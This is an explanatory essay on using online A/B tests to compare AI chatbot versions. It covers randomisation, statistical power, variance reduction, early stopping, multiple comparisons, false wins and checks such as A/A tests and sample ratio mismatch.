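# A/B tests on users as instruments for comparing AI system versions, and how far their validity is checked

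## What does it mean to use an A/B test as a measuring instrument?

An A/B test, also called an online controlled experiment, randomly assigns each user of a product to one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. The groups are called arms. The control arm keeps the current version, and the treatment arm gets the candidate. Web companies have long used such tests to choose between headlines, page layouts and ranking algorithms. Companies that build AI products now use them to choose between versions of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

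*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Most tests are probably toward the short end of that range, since Gupta and colleagues reported in 2019 that most experiments at 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less. A social media company may finish a test within a week, while a travel booking site often has to wait much longer to see behaviour change. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more.

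In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo described an A/B test as a measuring instrument made of a crowd of people. They complained that hardly anyone does more to evaluate the instrument than make the crowd large. If they are right, companies base thousands of product decisions a year on measurements whose quality they know little about.

### One test, step by step

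*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tests at Meta that can serve as an example. The product is a chatbot that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team deployed eight new versions of the underlying model and compared them with their predecessors in one-week tests.

An A/B test starts by randomly assigning eligible users to the treatment or the control arm, typically with 10% of traffic in each. Larger arms raise statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size, but they also expose more people to an untried model. Software usually calculates the assignment from the user's account number. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes how this works for an AI tool that generates screen designs. A hash function uses each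 user's permanent ID to assign the user to one of 1,000 buckets. Each arm receives 100 buckets, after four days at 1% of users per arm as a precaution. The same ID always maps to the same bucket, so a returning user sees the same version again.

Users are then exposed when they open a chat and the model assigned to their arm answers. Meta logs who was exposed and uses that log to decide whom to include in the analysis.

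The analysts next compute an outcome metric, one number for each user. Meta's "engagement breadth" metric is the fraction of periods in a week, which can be thought of as days, with some engagement from the user. Someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7, or about 0.43.

The last calculation compares the arms. The analysts average the scores within each arm and express the difference as a percentage, the lift:

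lift = 100 × (treatment mean ÷ control mean − 1)

Suppose the control arm averages 0.200 and the treatment arm 0.209, a lift of 4.5%. Control users are then active on 1.40 days a week and treatment users on 1.46, or one extra active day a week for every 16 people. This invented example is close to the 4.47% lift that Nie and colleagues report for version 11. They also give a confidence interval, a range of lifts compatible with the data. Their method is suited to ratios and lets the range extend further on one side than the other.

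The final step is to decide what to do with the result. Seven of Meta's eight versions showed a positive lift. In the exception, version 12, breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and a second metric, "engagement depth", fell by 2.9%. The team traced this to overfitting in training and adopted stricter limits for later versions. A test result rarely settles a release by itself. Sigerson and colleagues found agreement among their participants that estimated effects are one input among several, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that no aggregate metric captures. At Meta, a model also has to pass automated safety evaluation and a review by people who try to make it misbehave.

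### Why the difference counts as an effect of the version

An A/B test is meant to measure the treatment effect, the average difference in outcome that the candidate causes relative to the current version. Statisticians define it by assigning every user two potential outcomes for the week, Y(1) with the candidate and Y(0) with the current version. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average of this over all users is the average treatment effect. But each user lives through the week only once, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) uses the standard name for this obstacle, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

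Randomisation lets an A/B test estimate the average effect of a new version, though not its effect on any individual user. Because chance alone decides which version each user gets, both arms contain about the same proportions of enthusiasts, teenagers and people on holiday, and are similarly balanced on traits that nobody recorded. The control arm's average therefore estimates what the treatment arm's average would have been with the old version. The resulting estimate of the effect is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the random split.

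Other ways of comparing versions are much worse. If a company lets users opt in to a new chatbot, the keen ones choose it, and the effects of their keenness are mistaken for effects of the chatbot. If it switches everyone over and compares this month with last month, a school holiday may cause the difference. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) makes this point for a customer-support assistant. The team randomised by customer so that both groups experienced the same season and marketing campaigns and brought comparable problems. The team also compared the groups' records from before the test and found no material differences.

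All this holds only if one user's treatment doesn't affect other users' outcomes. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, illustrates the condition with an old farming example, in which rain washes fertiliser from one experimental plot into the next. Jeunen's concern is with systems that keep learning from all users' data during the test. In a simulation, several recommendation methods each had to find the best of 11 items, with click rates between 5% and 15%. When each method learned only from its own users, a method that spent some of its tries exploring did best. When all methods learned from the pooled data, greedy methods that explore little did best, because they could use what the exploring methods had found. A company relying on the pooled test would have shipped the wrong method. Jeunen acknowledges that the set-up is oversimplified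 and that nobody has established how large the distortion is in real products. This form of interference doesn't arise for a chatbot whose model stays fixed during the test.

The unit that the software randomises also matters. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that most tests of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, assign versions by conversation to get more independent data points. A student can therefore get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) takes the same approach with AI agents that write software, and compares users' ratings from 1 to 5. Assigning versions by conversation works for ratings of a single conversation but badly for return visits, since a student who comes back the next week has usually used both versions.

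A less obvious weakness is that some metrics leave users out. Meta's depth metric averages engagement over only the users who engaged at all, and the version being tested affects who those users are. Suppose 400 users in each arm send 10 messages each, and the candidate version also draws in 100 newcomers who send 5 each. Average depth falls from 10 to 9, although nobody sends fewer messages than before. Randomisation makes the full arms comparable, but not necessarily the users who remain after this filtering.

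Users must also actually be assigned to versions at random. Upworthy, an American media site, tested thousands of headlines on its readers. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reported that a fault in the site's caching, which stored ready-made copies of pages, had probably prevented random assignment for about half a year in 2013 and 2014. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, 22% of the researchers' published archive. More readers would not have helped, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

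### The crowd as an instrument

Welty and colleagues came to A/B tests from a more general complaint that AI researchers routinely announce that one system beats another without asking whether their test can detect a difference of that size. Physicists and engineers report a measurement together with the characteristics of the device that produced it, and nobody would use a metre stick to find out which of two sheets of paper is thicker. Welty and colleagues proposed addressing the problem with metrology, the science of measurement.

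They sorted the instruments that people build out of crowds into several types, including opinion polls, direct grading of a system's output, data labelling and A/B tests. An A/B test measures two versions of a system, with the crowd as the instrument and the differences in its behaviour as the readings. They wrote that A/B tests "rely purely on scale for statistical power and significance", and that people evaluate little else about them. By contrast, they considered the polling firm Gallup and the College Board, which runs the American SAT exam, extremely rigorous about their instruments.

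The paper's whole argument about A/B tests is those few sentences, which include no data or citation. The claim carries some weight because it came from people at a company that runs a great many such tests, but the paper does not demonstrate it. "Purely" is also too strong, because scale cannot replace random assignment, which a company has to build deliberately.

The vocabulary is the more lasting contribution. Its definitions come largely from the international vocabulary of metrology, published by a joint committee of the international measurement bodies (JCGM, 2012). They fit A/B tests quite well, although Welty and colleagues did not apply them that way.

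The indication is the value that an instrument displays, such as the position of a needle. In an A/B test, it is the difference between the arms, such as a lift of 4.47%. Like a pair of scales, the test shows how much the two versions differ but gives no absolute value for either.

The true value of a quantity is what a perfect measurement would yield. Metrologists hold that it is unknowable, partly because no definition of a quantity is ever complete. For example, "the effect on engagement" doesn't specify whose engagement, in which week or by which count. In an A/B test, the true value is also unknowable because, as noted earlier, we can never observe both of a user's potential outcomes. Even a test on every user in the world would not reveal it, so nobody can put a number on an A/B test's accuracy, meaning its closeness to the true value.

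Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same object agree, and it can be quantified. For an A/B test, it is how closely the measured lifts would agree if the test were rerun many times with new random splits of users. Companies seldom do this, but they can estimate how much the lift would vary from the variation among users within a single test, and express it as a confidence interval. Including more users reduces this variation in the lift.

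Metrologists distinguish two conditions for repeating a measurement. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, equipment and other conditions stay the same and the measurements are a short time apart. Reproducibility is precision when conditions such as the place, the operators or the measuring system change. The usual confidence interval covers only something like repeatability. It describes how the lift would vary with another draw of users from the same population in the same week, but not how it would vary in December, in Brazil, or after a competitor's launch. Some teams take such differences into account. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), on a programming assistant, does not multiply the gains of successive tests into one total, because the tests had different controls, periods and users.

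Resolution is the smallest change in the object being measured that produces a perceptible change in the reading. The nearest equivalent in an A/B test is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will detect with a chosen probability. A company can choose it in advance by choosing the number of users. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues ran small tests of three early versions. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, but all the lifts were positive, and the team took this consistency as early validation. It is modest evidence, because on any one metric, three versions that made no difference would still all give positive readings one time in eight.

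A measurement procedure is the full written recipe for a measurement, and for Welty and colleagues a change to the recipe creates a new instrument. By that standard, the design-tool test described above would count as two instruments, because the company replaced the models behind the tool's default mode halfway through, though it left the settings under test alone. A measurement principle is the phenomenon that makes an instrument work, such as the thermoelectric effect in a thermometer. Welty and colleagues wrote that crowd instruments mostly lack one and rest on intuition. An A/B test has a good principle for attributing a difference to a version, but no comparable principle that connects days of use with the quality of a chatbot.

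### The demonstration on word pairs

Welty and colleagues tried their method on a different crowd instrument, the WS353 dataset of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people rated the similarity of every pair from 0 to 10. Researchers score a language system by how well its ranking of the pairs matches the ranking by average human rating.

For repeatability, they computed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.59, just under the 0.6 that linguists usually expect of publishable data. For a typical pair, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For reproducibility, they collected the ratings again from 50 online workers. The new average ratings correlated well with the old ones, at 0.87, but some changed a lot. The rating for Arafat and peace, for example, fell from 6.73 to 1.19. The resolution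 was about 1.8 points. When two pairs' ratings differed by less than that, there was a more than 5% chance that people could not tell which pair was more similar.

They then took four systems whose published scores of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 suggest steady progress. They correlated each system with each of the 13 raters separately, giving every system 13 scores, and tested whether the averages differed. For the six pairwise comparisons, the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large if the two systems were equal) ranged from 0.19 to 0.72. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems.

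The verdict is weaker than it looks, because the reported statistics are consistent with a test that treats the 13 scores of one system and the 13 scores of another as coming from different people, although the same 13 raters supplied both. If a rater with odd opinions scores all four systems low, a paired test, which compares the systems rater by rater, would remove that shared variation and might well distinguish some of them. The four systems also kept the same order in two new collections of ratings, although the best system scored 0.670 on the last collection, lower than the worst had scored on the original.

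When each user in an A/B test sees only one version, the test can't compare the same user's behavior on both. All the variation between heavy and light users then adds noise to the comparison, and the test needs many users to average it out. Relying on scale is therefore partly a consequence of the design, and not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

### Four kinds of validity

Welty and colleagues acknowledged that metrology does not define validity, the extent to which a score represents what it is supposed to represent. They pointed to psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, for a definition. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar appeal for AI in general, calling for a synthesis of measurement methods from the physical and social sciences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches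 to assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that benchmarks and audits are often weak on validity as well. Neither paper is about A/B tests, but both suggest that Welty and colleagues' 2019 programme is still far from complete.

Social scientists commonly distinguish four kinds of validity. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* sets them out for trials of health and social programmes, and they translate easily:

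- Statistical conclusion validity: do the statistics justify the conclusion that the arms differ by more than chance?
- Internal validity: did the version cause the difference?
- External validity: would the difference hold for other users, places and times?
- Construct validity: does the metric reflect the construct, the thing that one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as benefit to the user?

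Adding users directly helps answer the statistical question. Internal validity depends on assigning users at random and preventing leaks between them. A test can do well on both and still leave the other two questions open. With ten times as many users, Meta could have narrowed the interval around version 11's 4.47% lift, but it would have learned nothing more about whether the lift would last into the following year or whether a chatbot that people open on more days is better for them.

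## How small a difference can a crowd of users detect?

Ten times as many users would have made Meta's confidence interval about three times narrower. The exact factor is the square root of ten, and it follows from the way chance errors average out. Suppose users' scores within an arm have variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The average over n users then has variance σ²/n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The two arms contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add up to 2σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the arms:

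SE = σ × √(2/n)

Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When two versions are equally good, chance produces such a reading in 5% of tests. For 80% power, four readings in five must pass that threshold, which happens when the true difference lies 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable effect, δ, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Putting δ = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of users that each arm needs:

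n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If half of a chatbot's users return within a week, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p) = 0.25, where p is the probability that a user returns. To detect a change of 1 percentage point in the return rate, a company needs 16 × 0.25/0.01² = 40,000 users per arm. To detect a change of 0.1 point, it needs 4 million per arm, because a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many users.

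Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the same rule and give an example of a test that ignored it. A website that collects A/B tests had publicised one in which a new landing page raised conversions (visits that end in the desired action, such as a purchase) by 337%. The old page had converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. To detect a 10% improvement on so low a rate, the test would have needed 41,642 visitors per arm. With about 80 per arm, its statistical power to detect that improvement was 3%. The three authors did not believe the result, having never seen a lift near that size in the tens of thousands of tests they had worked on at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft.

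### How large the effects usually are

A company has to choose δ before the test, and past tests are the best guide. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Power Analysis is Essential* that lifts on websites are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, effects rarely exceed 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised conversions by 6% in total, and the average successful test contributed 0.3%. If the return rate is 50%, a lift of 0.3% is 0.15 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 1.8 million users per arm.

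A new language model may well change behaviour more than a new button does. A lift of 4.47%, like the one Meta measured for version 11, would raise a 50% return rate by 2.2 percentage points, and a test with 8,000 users per arm could detect it. As a product matures, the remaining improvements get smaller. A firm with 100,000 weekly users can then still test large changes, but its tests are too imprecise to detect small ones.

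### Using what users did before the test

A company that can't increase n can still reduce σ². Much of the variation between users was there before the test began, since people who used the chatbot a lot last week tend to use it a lot this week. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed removing the predictable part. Their method goes by the name CUPED, for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". If Y is a user's score during the test, X the same user's score beforehand and X̄ the average of X over everyone in the test, the adjusted score is

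Y − θ(X − X̄)

The best θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. The adjusted score then has variance σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

Suppose the correlation is 0.7 in the chatbot example, as it would be if half of the users had been active in the week before the test and 85% of those came back during it, against 15% of the others. If the treatment arm happens to get 50.4% previously active users and the control arm 50.0%, the treatment arm will come out about 0.28 points ahead even if the new version makes no difference. CUPED subtracts those 0.28 points. The variance falls to 51% of its former value, so the company needs 20,400 users per arm instead of 40,000 to detect a change of 1 point, and about 2 million instead of 4 million to detect a change of 0.1 point.

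The adjustment introduces no bias, because the new version cannot have influenced what users did before they saw it, and randomisation gives both arms the same expected X. Adjusting for something users did during the test might remove part of the effect.

Welty and colleagues (2019) wrote that A/B tests rely purely on scale for statistical power. That claim was wrong when it appeared, because CUPED, which increases power without adding users, had already been public for six years. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, call CUPED the industry benchmark and cite its use at Netflix, Microsoft and Meta.

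The benefit of CUPED varies widely. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* measures it as an "effective traffic multiplier", 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a metric's variance that earlier behaviour explains. A correlation of 0.7 gives a multiplier of 1.96, which is equivalent to having almost twice as many users. In a 12-week sample of Microsoft's own tests, more than 68% of the metrics on one part of a product had a multiplier of 1.05 or less. On another part, more than 55% had a multiplier above 1.2, which corresponds to a correlation of just over 0.4. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore a generous assumption for many metrics. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) adds that many tests have no earlier data, or none that correlates with the metric. A newly launched chatbot has this problem because most of its users are new.

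A common variant of CUPED estimates a single θ from both arms together, which can make an experiment less precise. Zhang and colleagues report that at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, this variant more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments compared with making no adjustment. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the users. Estimating θ separately in each arm avoids the problem.

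### Why a few heavy users matter so much

Whether a user returns within a week is a convenient metric because each user scores 0 or 1, which limits the variance to at most 0.25. The same limit applies to Meta's breadth metric, which also runs from 0 to 1. The number of messages per user has no upper limit, and its variance depends on each user's squared distance from the mean, so a handful of extreme users can dominate it.

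If 999 of every 1,000 users send 10 messages a week on average, with a variance of 100, and the remaining one, perhaps a script, sends 1,000, the variance across all users rises to about 1,080. Detecting a difference of 0.1 messages per user would take 1.7 million users per arm with these heavy users included and 160,000 without them. Whichever arm happens to receive a few more heavy users will appear to have the better version.

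One remedy is to cap the metric, for example by counting at most 100 messages per user. In the example, this brings the variance back down to about 108. Another is to use a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme scores. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* combines it with CUPED. However, the metric then measures something else. If a new version leads the heaviest users to send twice as many messages, the capped metric will not show it. Microsoft also distinguishes capping, which alters the data, from CUPED, which estimates the original quantity more precisely.

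Small differences are hardest to detect in software sold to businesses, where a company may have to randomise whole customer accounts, which are few and vary greatly in size. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes a platform for such tests that adjusts for earlier behaviour, groups similar accounts and caps extreme values, because the sample alone gives too little statistical power.

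### Looking at the results before the test is over

The 5% false-positive rate holds for an analyst who looks at the data once, at the planned sample size, but most dashboards update every day. While a test runs, the measured difference drifts up and down by chance, and each look is another opportunity for it to be past the 1.96 threshold. An analyst who stops at the first significant result will therefore get false positives far more often than 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced looks, the rate is about 14%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested for one after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the simulations produced a false positive at some point.

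Studies disagree about whether companies stop A/B tests as soon as the result looks significant. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2,101 commercial experiments whose owners could follow the significance level daily. It concluded that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and that among these experiments the practice raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no sign of this behaviour in the p-values of 2,270 experiments run by 242 firms on an American e-commerce platform. Its simulations indicate that the method would have detected even a modest amount.

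The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Knowledge at Wharton's *what marketers are doing wrong in data analytics* dates Berman and colleagues' data to 2014, and firms may have learned since. The newer work also suggests that firms, unlike academics, have an economic reason to be honest with themselves, since a false win earns them nothing. Neither figure can safely be applied to companies that test AI models, but the older one shows that early stopping can be common when the software encourages it.

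Sequential tests let experimenters check results early without inflating the false positive rate. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defined p-values that remain correct whenever the experimenter decides to stop, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe how Adobe built the equivalent confidence intervals into a commercial product. In the survey simulation, a method of this type kept false positives below 5%. At any given sample size, the interval is wider than in a test with a fixed stopping point, because it has to allow for early looks that nobody may take.

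Group sequential designs need fewer users than tests that allow looks at any time, because they fix the number of looks in advance. With five looks, one classic scheme requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each look, instead of the 1.96 used for a single look, and a test that runs to the end needs about 23% more users to keep its power. Another scheme requires 4.56 standard errors at the first look and only 2.04 at the last. It needs only about 3% more users but rarely allows a very early stop. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let Them Peek* that the standard thresholds assume each day brings independent new information. On a real platform the same people come back day after day, so metrics on successive days are strongly correlated and the thresholds need adapting.

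### Testing many metrics

A company seldom looks at just one metric. It may check return visits, messages, ratings, response times and complaints, each broken down by country and device. If the two versions are identical, each metric still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For twelve independent metrics, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Real metrics overlap, which usually lowers the figure, but a team that checks enough of them will nearly always find one that appears to show an improvement. GitHub's published tests of Copilot, for instance, report several metrics without correcting for their number.

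The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of metrics. With twelve metrics, the threshold for each is 0.42%, or 2.87 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less even when the metrics overlap. To keep 80% power on each metric, the company in the running example would need about 70,000 users per arm instead of 40,000.

More lenient corrections control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. They detect more real effects but also let through more false ones. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that this is a poor trade-off for product tests. Someone screening thousands of candidates for further study can tolerate a few false positives, but a company that releases a feature because of one has made a possibly expensive mistake. When about 70% of the effects tested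 are zero, a large share of the extra discoveries will be false. The argument seems right for release decisions, though the strict correction also makes a company more likely to miss harm on a guardrail metric, one that must not get worse. A team can avoid much of the loss of sensitivity by naming one metric in advance as the basis for the decision and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Why the winning candidate looks better than it is

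Suppose a company tests ten candidate models against the current one, with 40,000 users in each arm, and none of the candidates changes the return rate. Each arm's average has a chance error of about 0.25 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten candidates' averages will exceed the true rate by about 1.5 times that error, so the top candidate will appear to gain nearly 0.4 points. Choosing the candidate with the highest average biases the estimate upward.

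Selecting only significant results also overstates improvements, even with a single candidate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a new version truly raises the return rate by 0.2 points. With 40,000 users per arm, the standard error is 0.35 points, so a measured difference must exceed 0.69 points to be significant. Any significant improvement therefore overstates the true effect by a factor of about 3.5 or more. The test's power is about 9%, and roughly one in fifteen of its significant results will point in the wrong direction.

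A published study of website design compared square with rounded buttons over 919 visits and reported 55% more clicks for the rounded ones, with a p-value of 0.037. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues set out to replicate the result on the website of an American theme park and on two Norwegian shopping sites, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. The lifts were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were 2%, a test as small as the original would exaggerate it about 28 times, on average, whenever it gave a significant result in the right direction. The combined estimate was a lift of 0.21%, and even the theme park's test, with 2.9 million users, had only 39% power to detect an improvement that small.

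A fresh test of the winner removes the bias, because the company did not use the new data to choose it. In the running example, this requires another 80,000 users and takes as many weeks as the first test. Some companies repeat only doubtful tests. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Kohavi reports that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at a p-value of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. Kohavi and Chen propose a similar procedure that extends only selected experiments, and report fewer false positives and more power with a small increase in running time.

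### How many wins are false?

A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a significant result when the version makes no difference. The chance that a given win is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many of the company's ideas work. Kohavi and colleagues' 2022 paper found the two confused in the documentation of a leading vendor of A/B testing software and in several books.

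Consider 1,000 well-run tests at a company where 10% of candidates are real improvements and the rest change nothing. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the 100 real improvements. Of the 900 useless candidates, 2.5% look significantly better by chance (the other 2.5% look worse), which makes 22 or 23. The company celebrates about 102 wins, and 22% of them are false. In general, if π is the share of candidates that change nothing,

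false-positive risk = 0.025π / (0.025π + power × (1 − π))

The 2022 paper applied this formula to success rates that companies or their staff had made public:

| Source of the success rate | Tests that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
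| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These figures are rough. Companies count successes differently, and they know only their rate of significant wins, some of which are false, rather than their true success rate. The formula also assumes that every unsuccessful candidate has exactly zero effect. Many are harmful, and a harmful version is less likely to look like an improvement, which lowers the risk of a false win, but early stopping and multiple metrics raise it.

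A large set of actual tests gives a similar estimate. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments on a commercial platform, using three statistical methods. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. The large number of changes that had no effect contributed more to these false results than low power did.

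The share of real improvements may be larger among new AI models than among website changes, because companies usually test models offline before any user sees them. If half of the models are real improvements, the formula gives a false-positive risk of only 3% at 80% power. Seven of eight versions of one Meta product showed positive lifts, which is consistent with a larger share, but the sample is small and covers only one product. For a team that releases a minor update every week, the share is probably closer to that for website changes.

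Repeating every winning test would nearly eliminate the false wins. In the example of 1,000 tests, fewer than one useless candidate would win twice. But only 64 of the 100 real improvements would win both tests, compared with 80 that would win the first, so the company would reject another 16 good versions to avoid about 22 useless ones. That may not be worth it for a small change to a chatbot's tone, but it makes more sense when the new model costs twice as much to run.

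### The error that stays

Everything so far concerns random error, which would differ if the company repeated the test with a new random split. A systematic error would be the same each time. The average squared error of a test is the sum of the two parts:

average squared error = 2σ²/n + bias²

Adding users reduces only random error. In metrology terms, it improves the test's precision and resolution, but accuracy can remain poor. Suppose that faulty logging misses one return in every hundred in the control arm, so that a true rate of 50% is recorded as 49.5%. An identical new version then appears to be half a point better. With 40,000 users per arm, the test will show a false win about 29% of the time. With 4 million per arm, it will do so practically every time, with a very narrow confidence interval. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) modelled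 user studies in computer security and similarly found that larger samples did not reduce the false-positive risk where bias was strong. A metric can also be systematically wrong, for instance if people send more messages because the answers are unclear.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, once tested a donation box with rounded corners and measured an effect of −15%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues recount that the staff found this implausibly large and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the two arms were unequal. A bug had made the treatment arm's share of the data vary between 50% and 100% during the test, so the two arms did not cover the same days in the same proportions. If the bug had shifted the result by only half a percent, the result would have looked like an ordinary finding.

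## Which faults in the experiment are routinely checked?

Wikimedia's staff noticed their bug only because the result looked absurd. A company that runs thousands of tests needs checks that can catch a fault even when the result looks plausible. The two most common checks are the A/A test, which gives both arms the same version, and a count of the users in each arm. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), has a chapter on each.

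### Giving both arms the same version

An A/A test assigns users, logs their behaviour and compares the arms in the usual way, but both arms get the same version, so the true effect is zero. On any one metric, about 5% of A/A tests should therefore give a significant result at the 5% level. A team that runs 1,000 of them should expect about 50 significant results, and will rarely see fewer than 36 or more than 64.

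A clear excess of significant A/A tests means something in the apparatus is wrong, possibly the standard error. Suppose a company randomises by user but analyses conversations as if they were independent. If each user has ten conversations, and any two from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 1.67 times the calculated one. About 24% of A/A tests will then be significant at the 5% level, instead of the expected 5%. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) mentions hidden dependencies and the after-effects of earlier experiments on some users as other possible causes.

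A single A/A test is weak evidence, since a sound system fails one in twenty and the faulty system in this example passes three in four. Teams can run many A/A tests with little effort by repeatedly splitting stored data from past weeks, but this checks only the statistics, because it doesn't involve live assignment or logging. A live A/A test checks those too, but it has a minimum detectable effect. With 40,000 users per arm, it would usually miss a logging fault like the one described earlier, which hid half a percentage point of the control arm's return rate.

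An A/A test also can't reveal a fault that arises only when the versions differ, so a team has to look for such faults in the real test. For example, the candidate version might crash on old phones before the software logs the visit.

### Counting the users

Suppose a company plans an even split of 100,000 users and finds 50,600 in the control arm and 49,400 in the treatment arm. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

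χ² = 600²/50,000 + 600²/50,000 = 14.4

The p-value is about 0.00015, so a correct even split would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 6,000 tests. This is a sample ratio mismatch, a split that differs from the planned one by more than chance is likely to produce.

Even a gap of 1.2% can distort the result, because the missing users are rarely a random selection. Suppose half of the recorded users in each arm came back, and 1,200 users are missing from the treatment arm. If none of the missing users came back, the treatment arm's true return rate is 48.8%, and if all of them did, it is 51.2%. The real effect could therefore be anywhere from −1.2 to +1.2 points, even before allowing for chance, while many improvements are worth only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the SRM Checker, a retired browser tool that flagged mismatches, describe this way of bounding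 the error and note that the bounds are often too wide to be useful.

The same page describes a real test with a planned even split that recorded 9,463 users in the control arm and 7,681 in the treatment arm, with conversion rates of 2.48% and 2.51%. The treatment, a new page, seemed slightly better, but it took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. If none of the roughly 1,800 missing users converted, the new page's true rate was 2.04%, about 18% lower than the old page's.

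Losing the most enthusiastic users of a new version from the data makes that version look worse than it is. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website that increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users had engaged so much with the longer carousel that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the result changed to a significant increase.

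Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, found a mismatch in about 6% of a year's tests at Microsoft. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% among tests that analyse only users who meet some condition, such as having visited a certain page. Both companies had already spent years removing the causes. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, no other company is known to have published its rate, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

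Mismatches can arise at every stage of a test. The software may put users in the wrong arm, one version may redirect people to another page, or a faulty join may drop records during processing. Analysts can also cause a mismatch. For example, if the new version adds a coupon field to the checkout page and analysts keep only users who saw the field, they remove nearly the whole control arm. They should keep everyone who visited the checkout page.

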